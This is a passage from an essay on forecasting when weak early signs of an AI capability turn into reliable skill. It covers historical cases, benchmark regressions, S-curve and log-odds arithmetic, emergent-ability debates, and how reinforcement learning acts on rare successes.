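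GPT-2's weak French, described in the last section, was a hint of the same skill, and language models took only about four years to become good at it. A forecaster who knew only that a machine had translated some sentences could not have distinguished the two cases. One difference visible at the time was that GPT-2's scores rose as OpenAI made the model larger, and OpenAI knew how to make it larger again. The Georgetown team had to write each new word and rule by hand, and the rules interfered with each other as their number grew.

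### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the gas and brake. The same year a team led by Ernst Dickmanns in Munich sent a car to Denmark and back. It drove itself for about 95% of the way, at times faster than 100 miles an hour.

Both percentages measure miles driven without help, which makes the cars look more reliable than they were. Each team attempted one journey, and neither completed it without help. A car that needs a person for 50 of 2,849 miles, without much warning of which 50, needs a person in the driver's seat the whole way. Most of the driving was also on highways, which have no pedestrians or cross traffic.

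In desert races for driverless vehicles, by contrast, an early hint of skill was soon followed by success. In March 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for any vehicle that could finish a course of about 140 miles, and the best one got a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course.

Driving on city streets took far longer. Mitchell lists the forecasts that followed. The *Guardian* told readers in a 2015 headline that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within twelve months. None of this had happened by mid-2021, when Mitchell was writing.

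Part of it has happened since. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Within its service areas, Waymo's driving is probably closer to reliable mastery than any other example in this section.

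It came about 25 years after the 1995 trips and used different methods. Waymo's cars rely on laser scanners, detailed maps and neural networks trained on enormous amounts of driving. At the start of 2026, the larger promise of a car that anyone can buy and that drives anywhere without supervision was still unfulfilled.

### Agents and puzzles that stayed on the cusp

Delays have been much shorter for language models. In spring 2023, programmers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scaffolds that let GPT-4 write its own list of tasks and work through it in a loop. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, says that many people expected these scaffolds to produce effective agents and that many startups followed, with underwhelming results. According to the essay, the most likely reason was that the models were bad at planning and at anything new.

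It also gives a more hopeful explanation, from the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A model that fails 5% of the time at each step completes a fifteen-step task only about 46% of the time, but at a 1% error rate it succeeds about 86% of the time. If accumulated errors were the problem, the agents weren't missing any particular ability and would start to work as the error rate fell.

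At the start of 2025, a skeptic could fairly point out that a competent AI agent had seemed one small improvement away with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Agents later became useful. According to a June progress report by METR (2026), they were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies and could finish projects that take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to check.

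So the hint was right, but a startup that bet on it in 2023 was around two years and several model generations early. The earlier models also weren't as close as they seemed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes, compared with about two hours for o3 and over five for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that fails half the time on three-and-a-half-minute tasks isn't close to replacing an employee, even if its best demonstration makes it look that way.

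Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, stayed low for years, even though most people find its puzzles fairly easy. The ARC Prize organization's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

Four years of scaling had thus raised the score by five points, and most of the remaining points came at once with models trained to reason before answering. The jump was a bit smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the benchmark's public practice puzzles and GPT-4o's 5% score understated its ability. Ryan Greenblatt had already got very good results from GPT-4o by having it write Python programs.

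### Scores that went down

In every case so far, later systems did no worse than earlier ones. In the next three, the skill got worse from one model to another, which is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on hints.

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of chatting. Given the moves of a chess game so far, it can play the next one. Mathieu Acher tested it against the chess program Stockfish and, in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), estimated its Elo rating at about 1750, which is better than most casual players. It attempted an illegal move in 16% of games. OpenAI's chat models, including the generally much stronger GPT-4, were less reliable at chess.

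The gap persisted in later models. The blogger Dynomight tested a range of them for *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), and GPT-4o and others lost badly to a weak setting of Stockfish that the 2023 model beat. In August 2025 o3 won an exhibition tournament for general-purpose models, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed from watching that it played at a rating of around 1200.

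Missing data probably doesn't explain this. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI mention in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Dynomight later got much better play from GPT-4o by giving it a few examples and having it repeat the whole game before each move. The model evidently still had some of the skill, and the chat format or the chat training interfered with it. A forecaster who had seen the 2023 result and expected the next chat model to play at a rating of 2000 would still have badly overestimated how well it played for users.

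The second case comes from a 2022 contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and its result, then judges whether taking the bet was the right decision. Suppose someone accepts a 90% chance of losing \$100 for a 10% chance of winning \$5, and wins. It was a bad decision, but larger models were more likely to call it a good one because the person won.

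Later models mostly reversed the decline. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computing power as the largest model in the contest. Performance was still falling on only four of the tasks, and on six it had fallen and then risen again. GPT-4 answered essentially every hindsight neglect question correctly, according to OpenAI's technical report (2023).

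The third case is about invented facts. OpenAI's system card for o3 (2025) reports that on PersonQA, a test about public figures, the older o1 made things up in 16% of cases and o3 in 33%. But o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. In the terms of the first section, its knowledge may have improved while its inclination to hold back got weaker. OpenAI reported that summer that GPT-5, when reasoning and using web search, was about 80% less likely than o3 to give an answer containing a factual error. The tests aren't the same, but the problem seems to have shrunk within one generation.

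These three cases are evidence against even the weakest version of the claim, that the next model will show some improvement. None began as an early hint in the strict sense, since the starting scores were well above 10%. That arguably makes them stronger evidence against the claim, because an established skill should be more likely to carry over to the next model than one that appears twice in a hundred attempts.

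### Judgment tasks

The most important case still undecided is work that depends on judgment. METR published new results on it on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, METR added 36 harder tasks in 12 categories to 222 older ones. Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check.

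In one of them, agents had to design a new evaluation that would help METR study AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Antipov adds that the models kept proposing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when METR had asked for another kind.

METR's grades on this task have nevertheless risen. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR didn't find any of the designs useful, so its bar must be lower than usefulness. As with the partial exploits in the last section, the grades show progress that a count of usable designs would miss.

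The zero may also be weak evidence. If METR's staff had scored twenty independent designs and rejected them all, the true rate of useful ones could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The models might already show an early hint of the skill, or they might be well short of one.

METR also tested whether models can judge work. They graded weaker models' designs much as METR's researchers did, but were too generous to models as strong as themselves or stronger. Antipov reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's work 0.2 higher than a human expert did. That is a large error, and developers would most like to replace human graders when the models being graded are this strong.

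A further task asked models to score critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than the estimated level of experts given five minutes per critique, but no public model matched experts given fifteen. On this task, the models show more than a hint of the skill but fall short of careful expert work. METR had already tested Opus 5.5 on conceptual argument before the model's release in September (METR, 2026).

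Other METR evaluations from 2026 found a similar split. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 for its June summary, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

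In one small test, a newer model did worse than an older one at this sort of work. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench* asked models to invent a benchmark that leading models fail but that is solvable in practice, and let them try again after each failure. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer GPT-5.5 struggled. This is one blogger's informal test, and a single success could easily be luck.

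It's too early to say where performance on hard-to-verify tasks is going, because a year of grades on a few tasks shows the direction so far but is hardly enough to estimate a rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told its reporters that he wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

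### Four ways to miss

The cases fall into four groups, depending on what happened after the hint.

| What happened | Cases | Time until strong performance |
|---|---|---|
| Late, by the same method | Inverse-scaling tasks that recovered in larger models | about a year or less |
| | Autonomous agents | about 2 years |
| Late, by another method | Machine translation | about 60 years |
| | Driverless taxis | about 25 years |
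| | ARC-AGI-1 | about 4 years |
| Lost between generations | Chess in OpenAI's chat models | not regained by August 2025 |
| | Avoiding invented facts (o1 to o3) | months |
| Still open | METR's judgment tasks | – |
| | Cars that drive anywhere | – |

Some of these placements are debatable. Agents are listed under the same method because they still run in a loop much like AutoGPT's, but developers now also train models to work in such loops. Anyone who counts that training as a new method would move agents down a row.

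The long delays were all for skills that needed another method. At the time, it was hard for a forecaster to tell whether the existing method would be enough. In early 2024, for example, informed people disagreed about whether larger models would solve the ARC puzzles without some new idea.

### What the misses have in common

In the older cases, people saw a machine do something easier than the job they were forecasting. Georgetown and IBM used hand-picked sentences, and the 1995 cars mostly drove on highways. The AutoGPT demonstrations that spread online were presumably the ones that had worked. In each case, the success rate on a fair sample of the real job would have been much lower, and possibly zero.

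The skills that models did not master also tend to be slow or expensive to check. A developer can test a program in seconds and reward the model for passing, which is one reason models improve faster at verifiable tasks. Nobody can check a research direction that way, and measuring how often a car causes serious injuries takes millions of miles of driving. But slow or expensive checking can't be the whole explanation, because translation has no automatic test of right and wrong either, and models became good at it by learning from an enormous supply of human translations. There is no comparable supply of graded examples for choosing research directions, so the success with translation may not carry over.

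Physical and visual work lags too. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers find it easier to match adults on intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. METR (2026) reported a similar gap in a January note on the limits of time horizons. Models' time horizons, the length of task they could handle, were about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

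Chess and invented facts share none of these features. A program can check a chess move instantly, for example. In both cases, a developer changed a model for other reasons, and a skill it was not protecting got worse. OpenAI had little commercial reason to protect chess, because few customers were paying for its assistants to play it.

METR's note also helps explain why the benchmarks in the last section contained so few misses. It says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If developers choose such tasks well, most of their benchmarks will show a low score followed by a quick rise. A hint deserves less confidence when it comes from a task that nobody selected for being nearly within reach, such as an unusual internal job at a company.

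### The record of "never"

People who doubted hints have also often been wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes a recurring pattern in which someone declares that language models can never do something and the next version does it. As late as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals."

The same essay shows how quickly this can happen. Its most persuasive evidence against general reasoning in language models was their performance on puzzles about rearranging colored blocks. Models improved with scale, but their scores dropped to almost nothing when researchers replaced the ordinary words with misleading or meaningless ones. Within months, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised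 ones. No earlier language model in their tests had reached 5% on the disguised version. The essay's author added a note saying the result should shift opinion significantly toward general reasoning.

The low score was an early hint, or just short of one, and the next model solved most of the puzzles. Anyone who read the low score as a permanent limit would have been wrong. The test's design may also explain part of the original failure because, according to the essay, a person would find the fully disguised puzzles nearly incomprehensible too.

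Even Bar-Hillel overreached when he argued in 1960 that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen," because that requires knowing the sizes of boxes and pens. Language models now handle the sentence easily. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder than expected.

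These reversals are good evidence against claims that a skill will never arrive, but much weaker evidence that a hinted skill will arrive in the next model, which is what most people who act on a hint need to know. Bar-Hillel was wrong about what programs could ever do, but a company that ignored the 1954 demonstration and kept hiring translators would have been right for decades. The overturned claims are also a skewed sample, like the founders' stories in the first section, because a "never" that still holds after two model generations gets little attention. The waits have become shorter, though. Among the language-model cases here, most of the skills that eventually arrived did so within about four years, and several took less than one.

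## Why can a score jump from a few percent to most tasks?

On Anthropic's Firefox test, the rate of working exploits rose from 0.8% to 72.4% in a single release. A score can jump like this without any sudden change inside the model, because the same improvement adds very little to a success rate near 0% or 100% but a lot to one near 50%.

### Steady gains on an S-curve

The S-shaped formula from the first section shows why:

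$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

$P$ is the chance of success, and $b$ is now the sharpness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. In log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})$$

So as long as $b$ stays the same, equal gains in ability add equal amounts of log-odds. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time, and every later generation adds exactly one unit of log-odds:

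| Generations after the hint | Success rate | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 13% | 8 |
| 3 | 29% | 16 |
| 4 | 53% | 24 |
| 5 | 75% | 22 |
| 6 | 89% | 14 |
| 7 | 96% | 7 |
| 8 | 98% | 3 |

The models improved by the same amount every time, but someone who follows only the success rate would probably report a slow start, a breakthrough around the third and fourth generations, and then a plateau. A small gain in ability adds about 13 times as many percentage points at a success rate of 50% as at 2%.

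Going from 2% to 4% takes 0.7 units of log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.8 needed to go from 10% to 20%, though the second gain is five times as large in percentage points. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has covered a bit less than a fifth of the 3.9 units between 2% and 50%. Getting from 50% to 99% takes another 4.6 units, so a model that started at 2% is still less than halfway to 99% when it reaches 50%.

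The gain of one unit per generation is only an illustration. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the Firefox score rose by about 5.8 units and the stricter ExploitGym score by about 2.5. The S-curve explains why a given gain in ability raises the score so much in the middle of the range, but not why some gains in ability are larger than others.

### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks make the rise sharper because errors accumulate, as they did for the agents of 2023. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time.

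If a model completes a 20-step task 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it must already get each step right about 82% of the time. To complete most attempts, it has to cut its error rate per step from about 18% to below 3.4%, roughly a factor of five. Completing 95% of attempts requires an error rate of about 0.26%, a further factor of 13. Having many steps therefore reduces the improvement needed to get from a hint to majority success, but makes the improvement needed to get from there to 95% the larger of the two.

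A 2% success rate on a long task is more promising than 2% on a single-step task, because the model can already do most of the steps. ExploitBench's steps are checkable, so a forecaster can see directly which ones the model completes.

Real errors aren't independent, though. An agent that tests its own work can repair mistakes and do better than the multiplication suggests. But if it misunderstands the assignment at the start, it will fail on every attempt, however well it carries out the steps.

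### Did the skill emerge, or did the test hide it?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues make the best-known argument that such jumps are unpredictable. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, and argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when performance rose sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

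Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it saw one example first, so it gave no hint of the skill on that version of the test. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested training a different kind. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and much the same design, later beat chance.

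The main reply came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's way of scoring creates many of the jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a close answer. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model to assign the highest probability to the right option on a multiple-choice question.

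Their explanation uses the same multiplication as the 20-step task. A language model writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If it gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets an entire $L$-token answer right with probability of about $p^L$. If three models of increasing size get single digits right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their average number of wrong digits on five-digit answers falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while their share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

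Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its relatives with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by roughly how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They then went back to all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

That second result matters more to anyone looking for early hints, because the small models already showed hints of arithmetic that the original tests were too small to detect.

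Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They warned that exact matching can make gradual gains look like emergence, but considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues addressed this point for one model family, Google's LaMDA. When they replaced right-or-wrong grades on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

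Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of their 12 datasets, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school math problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the two exams, they also measured the probability the model gave the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and found the same flat stretch. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this can happen without the model getting better at the task.

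A score of zero can therefore hide smooth progress, but it doesn't always. Once the models passed the threshold, their scores rose gradually. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on early hints, because a score reliably above chance would show that the model is already past the flat stretch.

All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice. An accountant can't use a sum with four correct digits out of five, and an exploit that stops one step short doesn't take over the machine. *Emergent Abilities* and *Mirage* are compatible because the useful result can arrive suddenly even though the underlying skill has been improving for years. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. A later section covers whether anyone can calculate in advance when the useful result will arrive.

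### Steep curves and shallow ones

How far a score jumps depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. If it falls steeply, a model does nearly all tasks below a certain difficulty and almost none above it, so a modest improvement lets it do nearly all the tasks just above that difficulty, which it used to fail. With a gentler decline, the same improvement raises success a little at every difficulty.

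*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls these two patterns crashing waves and rising tides, and tests which one describes ordinary work. The MIT team took 6,648 tasks, all involving text, from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations and wrote realistic examples of them. They had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer the examples. People with experience in each job gave 60,845 ratings without being told that the answers came from AI. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

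The curve was shallow. Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, enough to reduce the average success rate of 60% to about 53%. When the team analyzed METR's data on software and research tasks in the same way, they found a drop of 1.08, which would take a model from 60% to about 34%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a still steeper drop for these tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. The difference may arise because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, while fitting one curve to models of different strength tends to flatten it.

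Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons for the gap between their result and METR's:

- METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always get right. Leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed the slope (0.99 instead of 1.08).
- Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take. They would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap, which seems too much.
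- Long software tasks may contain more steps that depend on each other. One wrong step can break a program, while a long memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

They think differences between the tasks are probably the more important explanation, and the last item fits the arithmetic of the 20-step task. But a shallow curve can also mean that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Models had their lowest success rate, 49.8%, in legal work, where longer tasks were no harder for them than short ones, so something other than length made those tasks difficult. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope is below 0.25 per doubling for most models. The MIT slope comes to about 0.08 per doubling.

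The change over time is better evidence because it doesn't depend on task length being a good measure. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on roughly 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% to 70%. Across task lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Newer models improved by about the same log-odds on short and long tasks, whereas larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

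A rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters is about 0.35 units of log-odds a year. METR's figures for software imply about 1.8 a year, since the length of task that models could handle was doubling roughly every four months and each doubling adds 0.6. A skill would take about eleven years to get from 2% to 50% at the first pace and a little over two years at the second. The four benchmarks in the second section that passed 50% took even less time, between 9 and 22 months.

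The eleven years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Typical success rates in the MIT data run from 44% to 67%, so the study has very little evidence about skills that start at 2%. The team also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which probably removed many of the weakest skills. The models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software, and none was newer than August 2025. The study is good evidence that sudden jumps aren't the norm in everyday written work, but the software figures are probably a better guide to what follows an early hint on an agentic task.

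### What is one unit of ability?

All of these calculations assume that ability comes in equal units, like degrees of temperature. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores don't. A benchmark's designers choose which tasks to include, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 problems. A new model that scores 20 points higher than the last may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The essay recommends using most benchmarks only for rough rankings and milestones, and not extending their trend lines.

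Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt at a better scale that combines 41 benchmarks using the S-curve formula. Each model gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. These are the values that best fit all the known scores together. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare two models that have none in common. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

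Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion. When the index came out, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

This answers only part of the objection. Combining tests reduces the influence of any one designer's choices, but the equal spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Another shape would space the models differently. The index also treats each model's ability as a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that this isn't literally true and says the assumption was chosen for simplicity. It found, for example, that Claude models did better than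 predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images. According to the Forum essay, combining benchmarks may not help much, since 20 with the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

The objection is less serious for forecasting a particular score than for claims such as "twice as capable." A forecaster doesn't need to know what a unit of ability is, only whether the benchmark's log-odds will keep rising at the recent pace. A steady pace is still an assumption, but forecasters can test it against past scores.

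The index also shows how much slopes differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. By the same formula, going from 2% to 50% takes about 19 points on ARC-AGI and 49 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace continued, going from 2% to 50% would take about 16 months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and three and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

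A score can jump partly because a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so a model tends to master them together. The score rises slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard. This may be why the same two Claude models' scores differed so much more on Firefox, where nearly every success used the same two flaws, than on ExploitGym, which has 898 separate tasks.

A forecaster with a single score of 2% can't tell a steep benchmark from a shallow one. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with new benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. Most of the data came from the flat part of the curve, and they think their method made these benchmarks look harder than they were. Scores from two models of known ability would in principle reveal the slope. But if one model answers 1 question out of 100 correctly and the other answers 2, the estimated slope depends on one extra correct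 answer, which could easily be luck.

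## What do scale, data and reinforcement learning do to a weak skill?

The S-curve describes how a gain in ability becomes a gain in score. Developers raise ability mainly through more pretraining, better-chosen data and reinforcement learning. Of these, reinforcement learning depends most on whether the model already succeeds occasionally.

### More pretraining

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in a text. A larger model trained on more text can learn rarer patterns, so its average prediction error falls. This decline is regular enough for developers to use in planning. A later section covers the formulas.

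The average error is a poor measure of any one rare skill, though. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and the model's error on those tokens is ten times its average error. Mastering the skill completely would lower the average error by only 0.01%. A developer could predict the next model's average error almost perfectly and still not know whether the model will have the skill.

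Scale should help most when the training text contains examples of the skill. GPT-2 learned its weak French from roughly one part in 4,000 of its training text. Scale does less for habits that people seldom write down. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted how often models check their own work, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals or reason backward from the goal. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama generally did these things more than the 3-billion-parameter version, but it still rarely abandoned a failing approach. Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen did all four more often than either. One plausible reason is that their training data differed, since published solutions usually leave out failed attempts.

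The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that pretraining error predicts skills, but that this relationship can disappear when the test differs from the training data. Average scores can also hide changes in skill. As models grow, the average may barely change because scores on questions of one difficulty fall and then rise, while scores at another difficulty rise and then fall.

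### Practice built around hints

Developers can act on a hint once they see it. If a model writes a certain kind of program correctly 3% of the time, the developer knows that the task is within reach and already has a few successes to train on. The developer can also pay experts to write more examples, or build practice environments, which are collections of tasks with a way to check the results. *ReSyn* (2026) automates building these environments by generating questions together with programs that check the answers.

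The hint then partly causes the improvement it seemed to predict. A forecaster who has seen this happen with programming shouldn't expect the same from a skill that developers have no reason to train. For a dangerous skill, a developer may even keep relevant material out of training.

Developers publish little about what they train on, so the evidence on how training changes a weak skill is mostly indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked four measures of progress for a change of pace. Three jumped when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. The fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests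 that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

A program also scores WeirdML, where no acceleration was detected, so easy checking can't be the whole reason the other three sped up. Targeting fits the pattern better. But the comparison is weak because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

### One step of reinforcement learning

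In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for how strongly it pushes the model toward or away from attempt $i$:

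$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If one of a model's 100 attempts succeeds, the average score is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so the success gets a weight of about +9.95 and each failure about −0.10. Training then pushes the model strongly toward the successful attempt and slightly away from each of the 99 failures. If all 100 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

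Real training runs typically use groups of 8 or 16 attempts, so many groups contain no success even when the model can sometimes do the task. A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as useless. With eight independent attempts, the share of groups that give any signal depends on the success rate as follows:

| Success rate on the task | Groups of eight with a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
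| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Learning therefore tends to start slowly, speed up as successes become common, and slow down again when nearly every attempt succeeds. At a 1% success rate, about one group in 13 gives the model something to learn from, which is practical for a developer. At one success in a million attempts, it would take about 125,000 groups.

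These figures apply to a single task. A benchmark score of 1% gives no signal if the model always solves one task and never solves the other 99.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of tasks on which every attempt failed and the performance of saved copies of the model. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a weaker model fails more tasks whatever the training method.

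Reinforcement learning can improve a model's score while changing few of its preferred next tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), it raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 71.1% to 84.4%, but the trained model and the original preferred a different next token at only about 4% of positions.

### When every attempt fails

A developer can sometimes train a skill that starts at zero success by changing the practice tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small Qwen model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded, even after training with each of four methods, three of which were meant to help when successes are scarce. All four methods worked on a smaller network with three branches of three points, where the model began with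 about 20% success.

The model finally learned to solve the large networks when its practice included an equal number of medium-sized ones, with five branches of five points. When the extra networks had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and give up, which is useless when there are ten. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it mastered the easy half of its practice but none of the hard half.

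Partial credit can also get training started. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so that no model could have seen a solution. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training didn't help. They then rewarded the model for each test its program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

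At step 300, that model showed only a hint of the skill, below 1%, and this had hardly changed. By the end of training, it met the definition of reliable mastery, at least for new puzzles from the same family. Reaching that level took a deliberately designed warm-up and hundreds of examples of one narrow kind of puzzle.

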